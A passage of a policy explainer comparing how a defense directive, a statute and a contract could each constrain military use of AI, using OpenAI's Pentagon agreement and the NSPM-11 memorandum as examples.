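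The second term cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive as requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing under realistic conditions before deployment. OpenAI argued that the agreement would preserve those standards even if the Department later changed them, because it refers to policies as they stood at signing.

Suppose two companies supply the Army with identical software for a drone. One contract requires testing under "the directive dated 25 January 2023", and the other requires testing under "current Department policy". If the Deputy Secretary later signed a version that no longer required tests against adversaries who adapt, the second contract would permit the Army to skip those tests. The first company could still insist on them and claim a breach if the Army refused.

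Citing the directive by date protects only the provisions the contract mentions. OpenAI's published wording mentions the 2023 testing requirements but not the senior review, so the Department could abolish the review without affecting the contract term. The government's lawyers might also argue that this wording describes the directive but does not make the 2023 version binding forever. A clearer contract would state that the 2023 requirements continue to apply even if the Department replaces them.

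A contract that cites the 2023 version could also preserve its weaknesses. If a 2027 version added a maximum error rate, the contract would not require the Army to meet it, although Department policy would. A supplier could avoid this by requiring the Department to follow the 2023 text or the current one, whichever is stricter.

Besides relying on wording, OpenAI said that its models would run in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and that it would keep control of its own safety measures. A model in a distant data center cannot guide a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could choose a target and send the coordinates while the link worked. Running the models in the cloud therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule out all of them.

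Critics of OpenAI's agreement had reason to doubt that its terms matched Anthropic's limit, since the terms allow anything that law and policy allow. OpenAI's best defense is that it secured some safeguards and kept its engineers involved, while a company that loses its contract has no influence over what happens next.

### What NSPM-11 did to contracts

NSPM-11 strengthened the Department's position three months later. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It also orders them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations.

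The order clearly covers a remote switch that would let a company shut down a model during a battle. It is less clear whether the order covers a written promise by the Army not to use the model in a particular weapon. Such a promise would not physically prevent that use, but a company could go to court over it. The order might also apply to safety measures like OpenAI's if they caused a model to refuse a lawful military request. A single refusal to sign a contract would be hard to describe as a repeated pattern.

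### Directive, statute and contract compared

The three kinds of rule differ most in who can remove them.

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Officials and commanders inside the Department | In a day, once someone has drafted the new text |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the President, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Congress, through hearings and funding; courts in the few cases they agree to hear | Usually months or years |
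| Contract | The Department and the company together; the Department can usually end it alone | The company or the Department | Days or weeks if both agree |

A statute is the hardest to change, but outsiders might still struggle to enforce it. Someone who feared an autonomous weapon was unsafe would have to persuade a court that it had harmed or would soon harm them, and American judges are reluctant to intervene in military decisions. Enforcement would fall mostly to Congress, which needs accurate reports from the Department to know when something has gone wrong.

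A contract gives a company outside the government a direct interest in enforcing the rule. But the company must first discover a breach, and the relevant missions may be classified. It must then be willing to confront a large customer. If it does, the government can normally end the contract "for convenience", meaning without proving that the company did anything wrong, and pay what it owes.

Under current law, the Deputy Secretary could abolish the senior review in January 2027 by issuing a new directive, and the Department would have to notify the defense committees within 30 days. OpenAI's published terms would give it no obvious ground to object. Congress could refuse to fund a particular weapon, but troops could receive it before the next spending bill, which might be months away. If the Senate's draft had become law by then, a new directive could not remove the review. The Deputy Secretary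 would have to ask Congress to repeal the law or rely on any exemptions or waivers in it.
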